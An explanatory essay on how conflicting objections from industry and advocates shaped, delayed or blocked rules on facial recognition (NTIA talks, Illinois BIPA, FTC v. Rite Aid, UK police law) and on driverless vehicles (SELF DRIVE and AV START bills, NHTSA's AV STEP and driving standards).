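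In 2012 the Obama administration published a consumer privacy bill of rights, a set of principles without legal force. It asked the Commerce Department to bring companies and advocacy groups together to turn the principles into codes of conduct. According to *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, NTIA's official record of the talks, the agency announced on December 3, 2013 that facial recognition would be the second subject, after mobile apps. The aim was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for commercial use. No company had to adopt the code, but if a company publicly adopted it and then broke it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue the company for deceiving customers. NTIA had no power to impose privacy rules.

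### The dispute over consent

The participants first met on February 6, 2014, and NTIA lists eleven meetings and a conference call up to June 11, 2015. Early meetings covered how the technology works, what companies might use it for and how to define the terms. By December 2014 participants were discussing how long companies could keep templates, how to store them securely and how a person could withdraw from a database. NTIA lists no meetings for almost six months after that. The June 11 agenda included how and when companies must get consent, according to the law firm Mintz's *Recognizable Faces Disappear from Facial Recognition Meetings*.

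The talks broke down over whether a company must ever ask people's permission before identifying them by their faces. The advocates wanted *opt-in* consent, under which a company could identify only people who had already agreed. Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, said the advocates first proposed opt-in as a general guideline with exceptions. When industry did not accept that, they offered a narrower version, which industry did not accept either, according to Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*.

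On June 16, 2015, 16 months into the talks, nine privacy and consumer groups left. They included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In a joint statement released by EFF, they wrote that people should be able to walk down a street "without fear that companies they've never heard of are tracking their every movement". They said industry would not agree even to that.

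Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, accepted that people should have some control over their data. But he thought requiring companies to get consent in advance each time would be onerous, according to Politico's *Facial recognition talks in turmoil as privacy groups bail*. In an email quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*, he wrote, "We think we can reach consensus on transparency, notice, data security". He was also willing to give people a say over whether a company shared their data with outsiders.

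The advocates say industry rejected every form of opt-in. Szabo objected to asking for consent "each time," but that doesn't rebut their claim, since they had offered exceptions and then a narrower guideline. The document industry later approved supports their account, because it does not call for consent in any situation.

### What the final document asked of companies

NTIA said it was disappointed by the walkout but carried on with those who stayed. In July 2015 they compared two drafts, one of them by NetChoice, according to Next TV's *NetChoice Praises NTIA Facial Recognition Effort*. The privacy groups objected again in March 2016. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy complained that the drafts allowed unlimited use of people's most personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates continue to reject facial recognition code of conduct*. On June 15, 2016,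 three meetings after the walkout, the remaining participants agreed on a text and ended the talks.

The result, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, is three pages long and mostly lists things that companies are "encouraged" to do, such as publishing their policies and putting up a notice where they use the technology on their premises. A company that identifies people is encouraged to let them control whether it shares their templates with an outside firm that doesn't already have them. Before using the technology, companies are also encouraged to "consider" whether people enrol voluntarily and whether the data could affect someone's access to a job, housing, credit or healthcare. The document doesn't suggest what to do if the answers are worrying. Its strongest wording is that companies "should" protect the data with reasonable safeguards.

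The recommendations do not cover government use, counting shoppers without identifying them, or security uses such as catching shoplifters. One footnote mentions "personal wellness data", a phrase apparently left over from another code.

NetChoice, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Interactive Advertising Bureau welcomed the outcome, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. Szabo said that developers would now have "rules of the road". In the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), the groups that had left replied that "consumers have no say" under these practices. They pointed out that the practices did not even encourage companies to let people correct or delete their data, only to disclose that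 option if they already offered it.

### Why industry had little to lose

Kaminski (2016) offers one explanation in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, a law review article on NTIA's privacy talks. A *penalty default* is an outcome that applies if negotiators fail to agree, and that at least one of them badly wants to avoid. It gives that party a reason to make concessions and share what it knows. Without strong federal privacy law, companies in the NTIA talks faced no such threat. If the talks failed, they could keep using facial recognition as before in most of the country.

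Kaminski adds that companies may even have seen the talks as a source of penalties, because adopting a code meant making a promise, and the FTC could act against a company that broke it. Grant (2015) gave a similar explanation from the consumer side on the day of the walkout, writing in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that companies had "no incentive" to accept limits on their business.

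Even without an agreement, state laws in Illinois and Texas required consent, which gave about one in eight Americans a legal right to biometric privacy, according to The Intercept. Facebook was facing a lawsuit under the Illinois law. Bedoya feared that a weak national code would undermine these state laws, so the advocates also had a reason to prefer no agreement to a weak one.

The two sides wanted opposite things on consent, but they were mostly objecting to each other's texts rather than to one government proposal. Their dispute didn't stop a binding rule, because NTIA couldn't issue one. The administration had also proposed privacy legislation, but it already had poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress.

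Companies kept expanding their use of the technology after the talks. Clearview AI, which copies photos from websites so that police can search them by face, had about 3 billion images by early 2020 and claimed more than 50 billion by 2024.

### Illinois lets people sue

Illinois had settled the question of consent in 2008, before most companies had much at stake. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and people feared it would sell their prints. The legislature responded with the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Before collecting any of these, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's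 written consent.

The law also has a *private right of action*, which lets individuals sue over a violation without waiting for the government to act. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general, who brought the first case in 2022.

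Facebook settled the Illinois case over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million, Google settled one over Google Photos for $100 million, and TikTok paid $92 million. In November 2021 Facebook said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion templates. It did not give the lawsuit as the reason, but few American privacy laws have been linked to such a large change in a company's behaviour. A determined attorney general can win even more. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, but that was 15 years after the state passed its law.

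Allowing private lawsuits also created problems. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company broke the law each time it scanned a person without consent, not just the first time. An employee who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year is scanned 500 times, and at $5,000 a scan could claim $2.5 million for that year. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion, and the company and its supporters warned of "annihilative liability", as ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* (2026) recounts. The court suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

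In August 2024 the legislature limited damages to one recovery per person for repeated scans made in the same way. The employee in the example could then recover at most $5,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, applied this limit to cases that were already pending when the amendment passed. Experts expect the decision to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026), although state courts have final authority over Illinois law.

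The lawsuits have not always served the people whose faces were scanned. Clearview had little cash, so it agreed to settle a group of cases by giving the people in its database a stake in the company. In July 2026 a federal appeals panel threw out the deal, finding that the lawyers had designed it largely to keep a chance at a large future payment, according to Bilyk's *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say* (2026).

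Business groups and privacy advocates disagreed about the Illinois law much as they had at NTIA, but here stalemate favoured the advocates, because the existing law stayed in force unless its critics could assemble a majority to change it. In 2016 a state senator proposed exempting scans of photographs, which would have weakened the case against Facebook, but shelved the idea after objections. The 2024 amendment passed only under the threat of multibillion-dollar awards, and it left the consent requirement in place.

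### The FTC and Rite Aid

The FTC can write national rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. In August 2022 it asked the public whether it should write rules on commercial surveillance, including the use of biometric data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the agency lacked the authority for such broad rules, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued the FAA over drones, called for strong ones. The FTC had not published a proposed rule by the time its chair, Lina Khan, left in January 2025. The conflict may have contributed to the delay, but Congress has also required extra steps for these rules since 1975, which makes them slow to write even when there is little opposition.

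The FTC acted under its existing powers instead. In May 2023 it issued a policy statement that created no new duties but explained when the use of biometric data could already be illegal. Examples included secretly collecting the data and failing to assess foreseeable harms, train staff or check whether the technology worked.

In December 2023 the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed people around stores, searched them or publicly accused them of theft. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance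 for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

Rite Aid was using this system throughout the NTIA talks. The 2016 document would not have restrained the company, because the participants had excluded measures against shoplifting from its scope.

The FTC can bring a case against one company without satisfying both camps, since it has to prove its claims only against that company. But the order bound only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025. Other retailers had a warning about what the FTC considered unfair, but no binding national standard.

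### Washington State's compromise

In 2019 Washington's legislature considered a broad privacy bill with provisions on facial recognition. Microsoft, which is based in the state, supported the bill and the ACLU opposed it. The bill failed. In 2020 legislators put government use of facial recognition into a separate bill, which Governor Jay Inslee signed that March. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked at Microsoft.

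The law took effect in July 2021. State and local agencies must publish a report on any facial recognition system they plan to use and take public comments. A trained person must review decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and vendors must allow independent tests of accuracy and bias. Police generally need a warrant for continuous surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies.

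Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the law a breakthrough. The ACLU of Washington wanted a moratorium and argued that the safeguards would legitimise a technology that communities had not agreed to accept. A moratorium is hard to combine with the regulated use that Microsoft wanted, but the legislature didn't need both sides' consent and chose regulated use. The dispute may have contributed to a delay of about a year.

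The legislature's other privacy bill that session, which covered companies' use of personal data, failed because the two chambers could not agree on whether to let individuals sue. That right had made the Illinois law effective. Government use was easier to legislate on, partly because the rules would apply to the companies' customers and not to the companies themselves.

The ACLU's position also survived locally. In June 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, barred its agencies, including the sheriff's office, from using facial recognition. The state law set minimum safeguards but did not stop local governments from going further.

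### Congress and the moratorium bills

Members of Congress introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in 2020, 2021 and 2023. It would have barred federal agencies from using the technology unless Congress specifically allowed it, and withheld some federal grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits. It passed neither chamber.

Opponents argued that a ban would give up a useful tool. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Facial Recognition Technology* that the technology will spread anyway because people find it convenient and it helps public safety, and proposed guardrails instead of a ban. It also cited a 2021 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, that found large gains in accuracy and fewer errors linked to race or gender in the best-performing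 systems. Better accuracy answers the objection that facial recognition misidentifies people, but not the objection that governments could use an accurate system to track everyone.

Some members wanted a ban and others preferred rules such as warrant requirements, which probably made a majority harder to find. But most bills in Congress never get a vote, and the moratorium would also have needed support from members who saw no problem to fix. The bills' failure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of opposing objections.

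Meanwhile, federal use became widespread. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that 20 of 42 surveyed federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems. In 2023 it found that staff at several agencies had run about 60,000 searches before their agencies required any training in the technology.

In June 2020 Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Clearview set no such condition and kept selling to police.

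### Face scans at the border

In 1996 Congress first ordered a system to record when non-citizens enter and leave the country, and it later required the system to use biometric data. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a rule on face scans in November 2020 and reopened it for comments in early 2021. The final rule appeared in October 2025 and took effect that December. It allows officials to photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave, including children under 14 and people over 79, whom the old regulations exempted. It also removes a rule that limited departure checks to pilot programmes at no more than 15 airports and seaports. US citizens can ask for a manual passport check instead of a face scan.

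The main objections came from privacy and civil liberties groups, which thought the proposal went too far, so opposing objections are a weak explanation for the five-year wait. A new president took office two months after the proposal, which probably slowed it. Officials also had little reason to hurry because existing law already let them scan most arriving travellers.

Customs and Border Protection had, by its own count, used face comparison on more than 50 million travellers by late 2020. It was using the technology for arrivals at every US international airport by mid-2022, and the count passed 300 million in 2023. So most of the growth that critics wanted the government to justify happened before the rule was final.

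### Britain's planned law for the police

British police use *live facial recognition*, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a list of wanted people. No law deals specifically with it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over who to look for and where to place the cameras. Police forces responded by tightening their own policies, and the government did not bring in a specific law.

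Police forces in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to a count the Guardian published in 2025.

In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, began consulting on a new legal framework. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch welcomed the consultation in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), but complained that facial recognition had spread across police forces and private companies without specific legislation. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter listing what they considered the minimum human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). The trade association techUK also said its members supported clear and consistent regulation. Critics and suppliers both wanted a law, but they did not necessarily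 agree on what it should contain.

The Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks of the consultation's close on February 12, 2026. The ministry published the response on November 4, almost six months late. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) acknowledged "differing views on how a future framework should be constituted" but did not give them as the reason for the delay.

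The government plans a law that would let police use live facial recognition only when they have reason to think wanted people could be in the area. Technologies would need independent testing for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The government would also write legal codes of practice for police and for private businesses such as shops, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

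The same ministry is promoting the technology, and has spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to police in England and Wales. It credits fixed cameras tested in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and reports that crime there fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year. The arrests are evidence that the cameras help find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because crime might have fallen anyway and the ministry does not compare Croydon with similar areas without cameras.

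The Home Office's enthusiasm for facial recognition is a plausible rival explanation for the years without a law. A government that wants the police to use a technology has less reason to restrict it quickly, whatever critics say. It may still want a law eventually, since clear legal powers would protect police forces from another defeat in court.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked what tests of necessity and proportionality would apply, how the government would enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Civil liberties groups and the police are most likely to disagree on these points, which the government has left for later.

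When Webster made his statement on November 17, 2026, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework. Eight days later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). Until Parliament passes the bill, police can keep using live facial recognition under a patchwork of general laws and their own policies.

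## Driverless cars and trucks, failed bills and late rules

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic laws. In a driverless car, a computer does the driver's job, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which helped write and then abandon the truck speed limiter rule, has standards for brakes, lights and windscreen wipers but none for how well a computer drives. It issued its first guidance on driverless cars in 2016 and did not announce work on a binding driving standard until March 2026. Meanwhile, Congress tried to pass a law on driverless cars.

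### What each side wanted from Congress

The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 without a dissenting vote. A Senate committee unanimously approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, the next month. Both bills would have let carmakers sell far more vehicles that do not meet every federal standard. Existing law lets NHTSA exempt vehicles from the standards, but it caps most exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. The House bill would have raised the cap to 100,000 and the Senate bill to about 80,000, according to *Self-Driving Bill Hits Dead End In U.S. Senate* (Laing, 2018).

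The bills also dealt with *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Existing law stops states from setting a standard that differs from NHTSA's for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. The bills would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of driverless cars even where NHTSA had no standard.

Carmakers wanted both changes. Their trade group, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, warned of an "unworkable patchwork of conflicting state laws and regulations". Companies designing cars without steering wheels or pedals also needed to sell more than a few thousand of them to recover their costs.

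The American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents trial lawyers, wanted to protect the right to sue. It feared that preemption would eliminate injury claims under state law, and that companies would use *arbitration clauses*, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and which a passenger might accept without noticing when ordering a ride. In May 2018 the Supreme Court upheld clauses that required workers to arbitrate their disputes individually. After that defeat, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives*, the lawyers demanded that the bill ban clauses agreed before a dispute arose. The institute, a free-market think tank, called the demand self-serving and at most tangential to the bill. Trial lawyers did have money at stake, but there was no federal driving standard,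 so the threat of a lawsuit was one of the few legal pressures on companies to make their cars drive safely.

Safety groups thought the whole bill was too weak. In November 2018 dozens of safety, consumer, medical, cycling and police organisations sent senators a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018). They wanted smaller exemptions, public data on how the cars performed, and minimum federal standards for protection against hacking, for what a car can "see" and for the handover between computer and human. They also wanted states to stay free to act until federal standards existed. They warned that the bill could put millions of exempt vehicles on the road. Ten manufacturers using the Senate bill's full allowance would have sold 800,000 a year between them, so reaching millions would have taken several years and much more demand than there was in 2018.

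The trial lawyers and safety groups both wanted a stricter bill, and the carmakers supported the existing one, so these were not opposed objections in the strict sense. The conflict was over how much the Senate could add before it lost the carmakers' support.

### The deal of late 2018

Senator Gary Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the resistance partly on the House's speed. Its unanimous vote alerted groups that had not been paying attention, and they took their concerns to the Senate. The sponsors hoped to attach the bill to a year-end spending law and needed broad support from both parties to do so. Senator John Thune, the lead sponsor, said the trial lawyers were a "big part of the equation" in winning over Democrats, according to Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*.

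After months of negotiation, committee staff released a new draft on a Monday in late 2018. It preserved claims under state law and limited forced arbitration, though only for people injured or killed by a driverless car and their families. The AAJ said it could support this language, but warned that it had not yet read the rest of the draft and might find other problems. By Friday it had read the whole text and opposed the bill, because it believed several new sections would harm passengers and other road users. It offered to reconsider if the staff produced another draft.

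The concession therefore won support for one section, and that support lasted less than a week. The AAJ had negotiated over two issues, but the sponsors needed its approval of the entire bill, and every late addition gave the AAJ something new to object to. Safety groups had asked for different things, such as smaller exemptions, so a deal on lawsuits gave them little reason to drop their opposition. The spending deadline made matters worse by forcing the sponsors to announce progress before their new allies had finished reading the text.

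The Senate passed a short-term funding bill with nothing about driverless cars in it, and Congress then became stuck in a dispute over money for a border wall, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018). AV START might therefore have been left out of the funding bill even with the AAJ's support. Peters and Thune promised to try again, but Congress has not passed a comparable law since.

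Both sides had reason to regret the result. A Toyota official called it a missed opportunity, and Peters complained that companies would go on testing cars on public roads "completely unregulated". Safety advocates celebrated, although they did not get the data and standards that a better bill might have required. They had preferred no law to this one, much as the privacy groups had when they left the facial recognition talks.

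### What companies may do without a new rule

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, without prior government approval. Because no standard covers automated driving, a company can add sensors and a computer to an ordinary car that meets them all and operate it without a driver wherever state law allows. A car built without manual controls is harder to sell because older standards were written for human drivers. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot pedal.

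The fallback therefore depends on the vehicle:

| Vehicle | What the law allows without a new rule | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car with ordinary controls | Companies may sell and operate it, subject to state law | Companies that already run such cars |
| Driverless car without manual controls | Companies may not sell it without an exemption | Competitors whose cars keep the controls, and opponents of driverless cars |
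| Heavy driverless truck in a state that allows it | Companies may run it, but some federal trucking rules assume a driver in the cab | Developers already on the road |
| Heavy driverless truck in California before April 2026 | Companies could not run it on public roads | Truck drivers and their unions |

This split suggests that companies in the industry don't all want delay. A company whose cars have steering wheels can easily wait for a federal rule, but one with a purpose-built robotaxi can't, and may accept new duties in return for permission to sell it, as drone companies did with Remote ID.

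NHTSA has begun to remove the obstacles for vehicles that no human can drive. Between March and June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirements for a gear display, windscreen wipers and defrosters in these vehicles, and to let manufacturers put the tyre information label on the left side if there is no driver's side. A fourth proposal would drop the brake pedal requirement but keep the same stopping distances. The braking test would start when the computer sends the braking command rather than when a foot presses the pedal, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These rules are comparatively easy to write because the agency already knows how to measure the result.

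### From voluntary guidance to a withdrawn programme

In 2016 NHTSA issued voluntary guidance that asked companies to describe how they handled 15 safety topics, and it cut the list to 12 the following year. In 2018 the agency asked for ideas on a national pilot programme for testing driverless cars, but by June 2021 it was planning to drop the plan. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, urged the agency to continue and called the pilot a "significant leadership opportunity", according to *Alliance urges NHTSA to reconsider withdrawal from self-driving pilot program* (2021).

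In December 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a broader safety framework. It proposed to look at how a system senses its surroundings, interprets them, plans a route and controls the vehicle. It also wrote that a binding standard might be premature. The request was a step that comes before a proposed rule, but NHTSA did not go on to propose a driving standard.

The agency published a proposed rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump returned to office. The rule would have created a voluntary programme called AV STEP, with two levels of participation. Companies would have reported data to the agency and the public and let independent assessors examine their safety work. In return, they could have had easier access to exemptions.

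Commenters disagreed about whether AV STEP demanded too much of companies or too little. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which had wanted to save the pilot programme, now warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants, according to Crowell & Moring. The ACES Mobility Coalition complained of "unnecessary reporting burdens". The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory because it thought unproven technology should not operate in unpredictable conditions. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, had serious safety concerns about a voluntary scheme too. Commenters also disagreed about whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

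These objections conflicted, because an easier programme would have attracted more companies but given the safety groups less, while a compulsory one would have imposed on every company the burdens that the Alliance disliked. NHTSA cited both complaints when it withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. It wrote that industry participation would have been "minimal", and that safety advocates feared a voluntary programme would not be "a sufficiently comprehensive regulatory tool", as quoted by Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington. Neither the truck agencies nor the FAA came as close to admitting a stalemate.

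A strong rival explanation, however, is that the administration had probably already decided to drop AV STEP, and the comments gave the agency a respectable reason to do so. The new administration had announced its own framework for driverless vehicles in April 2025, 14 months before the withdrawal, and never moved AV STEP forward. Inside Global Tech called the withdrawal "unsurprising" for that reason. NHTSA also listed its progress on other initiatives among its grounds. By then it had made exemptions easier to get. This gave companies much of what they might have wanted from AV STEP without the programme's duty to publish data, whereas a true stalemate would have left both sides with nothing.

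### Why NHTSA has no driving standard

NHTSA has never published a draft driving standard for anyone to oppose, so opposing objections can't explain the lack of one in the same way. The better explanation for the early years is that there was no agreed way to test a computer's driving.

A federal vehicle standard must by law meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they must be able to determine before a sale whether a car passes. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer must "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A braking test works well for this because the tester simply drives at a set speed, brakes and measures the stopping distance.

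Driving in traffic has no equivalent single measurement. A regulator could test a car in particular situations, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, but it has to choose which ones. If it publishes the exact tests, companies can train systems that pass them but still fail in other situations. If it varies the tests unpredictably, a manufacturer can't be certain in advance of passing.

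Regulators can't easily settle the dispute with crash statistics. In 2017 about 37,000 people died on American roads over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.16 deaths for every 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 260 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need a death-free record about that long to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars were safer than average. It can't build that record until its cars are on the road in large numbers, and a software update can change how they drive. Injuries are much more common, so a company could compare injury rates sooner, but they are a less direct guide to the risk of death.

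In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described ongoing research on simulation, closed-course tests, tests that mix virtual and real objects, and methods for choosing scenarios. It was also studying independent trip recorders to check what a system had detected. So the difficulty is not just an excuse.

But it does not explain all of the delay. The report is dated March 2026, the month NHTSA announced that it would write driving requirements, so the agency did not need to finish the research before starting. It could also have begun with a narrower requirement. In 2018 John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, proposed giving cars a vision test like the one people take for a driving licence. A test of whether a car detects a pedestrian at a given distance, in the dark or in rain, would have been much easier to define than a test of driving as a whole.

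The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all relied on guidance instead of a standard. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* blames "years of AV policy inaction" under President Biden. That is selective, since NHTSA had chosen voluntary guidance during Trump's first term, and under Duffy it withdrew the programme it had proposed under Biden. NHTSA is also slow with simpler rules, such as its rear-camera rule, which it finished three years after the statutory deadline. Congress has set no deadline for a driving standard.

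By 2026, incidents involving driverless cars had drawn attention to the lack of a rule, as the Gulf oil spill had done for offshore drilling. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some of them drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison called on developers to stop their vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews.

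NHTSA announced the rulemaking on March 10, 2026 and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things that a car must be able to do on the road, and a test for each. The first step is a request for comments, scheduled for October 2026. The administration has classed the rulemaking as deregulatory, apparently because one federal test would replace a patchwork of state requirements. That label helps the rule get past the order to remove ten rules for every new one. The schedule is tight, since the agency must still draft a proposal, take comments on it and get the final text through White House review. If companies and safety groups disagree over how hard the tests should be, they will be objecting to an actual draft for the first time.

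### Crash reports and exemptions

In the meantime, NHTSA used its existing powers. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving driverless systems and *Level 2* driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Until then, the agency had learned about such crashes haphazardly from the press, the police or companies that volunteered the information. It issued the order as an enforcement measure and did not have to propose a rule first, so the two camps had no draft to oppose.

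The agency shortened the reporting requirements in 2025. Companies no longer have to duplicate each other's reports of the same crash, and a company with nothing to report no longer has to file a monthly statement. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. From June to the end of 2025, they reported 517 crashes involving driverless systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026 the agency's contacts with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

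The recalls are good evidence that the order has practical value. The crash totals are harder to interpret because they don't include how many miles the vehicles drove or who was at fault. The totals for driver assistance and self-driving cars also aren't comparable, since far more cars have driver assistance than drive themselves. The order's speed is also a weakness, because an administration can loosen it as quickly as it issued it. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to undo.

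NHTSA has two kinds of exemption for vehicles that do not meet a safety standard. *Special exemptions* cover research, demonstrations and similar uses. From 2016 to 2025 the agency gave them to more than 460 imported driverless vehicles in 31 states. Until April 2025 it did not offer them for vehicles built in the United States, which unintentionally put domestic developers at a disadvantage.

*General exemptions* allow commercial use, but NHTSA must publish each application, take comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. A manufacturer usually has to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. These applications moved slowly. General Motors asked in January 2018 to deploy a car without a steering wheel, and withdrew the request in 2020 before NHTSA decided. The agency approved a small delivery vehicle from Nuro that year, but it carried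 no people.

NHTSA attributes the slowness to applications that lacked information, which meant staff had to keep going back to the companies, and to its own attempt to set conditions at the start that would suit a vehicle for its whole life. Since June 2025 it has set initial conditions that match what the vehicle can currently do, and it changes them as the technology develops or problems appear. This is quicker and lets the agency tighten conditions as well as loosen them. It also delays some important decisions, such as whether a fleet may expand, until after the public has commented.

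Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied in September 2025 for exemptions from parts of eight standards. NHTSA received more than 100 comments. Supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups representing blind and disabled people, while labour unions and some individuals were critical. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, about ten months after the application, the agency had granted the first commercial exemption for a driverless passenger car. Commenters disagreed about Zoox, as they had about AV STEP, but NHTSA still reached a decision. It had only one application to judge, against criteria Congress had already written.

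Cities still want more say. When NHTSA asked for views on its framework that summer, NACTO, an association of city transport officials, replied in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that a national system must meet the needs of cities and first responders.

### The UN regulation and the bills before Congress

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a global regulation for driverless vehicles after about five years of preparation. The United States, China, Japan, the European Union, Britain and Canada supported it. The regulation avoids part of the testing problem by requiring checks on the manufacturer as well as the car. A company must run a safety management system, show how it tested the vehicle, monitor it after sale and submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

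Regulators elsewhere can apply this approach because they approve vehicles before sale. Britain had chosen government authorisation in its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024. The approach fits American law less easily, because judging whether a safety case is convincing is not an objective test that a manufacturer can run itself. The regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA adopts its contents through rulemaking. Inside Global Tech notes that the agency welcomed the vote but said little about its plans. Still, the agreement shows that governments could settle on requirements for driverless cars before they had a complete set of driving tests.

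Members of Congress have also proposed new bills. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for driverless vehicles and let developers leave out manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give the agency one year to decide on each exemption application and require it to review all its standards every four years. Both bills would give the agency less discretion, as the safety groups wanted in 2018, but those groups would judge the new bills by what the rules must contain.

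Legislation on driverless trucks has moved further. In May 2026 a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with support from both parties. It would set federal safety requirements for commercial driverless vehicles and let the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) override some state rules. Operators would have to report incidents, and a human would have to ride in driverless school buses and in vehicles carrying hazardous materials. Industry has largely supported the bill despite these duties. Its sponsors, like those in 2018, have attached driverless vehicle provisions to a larger bill that Congress has strong reasons to pass. Unlike AV START, this bill pairs preemption with federal requirements, which addresses one of the safety groups' main complaints about the earlier bill.

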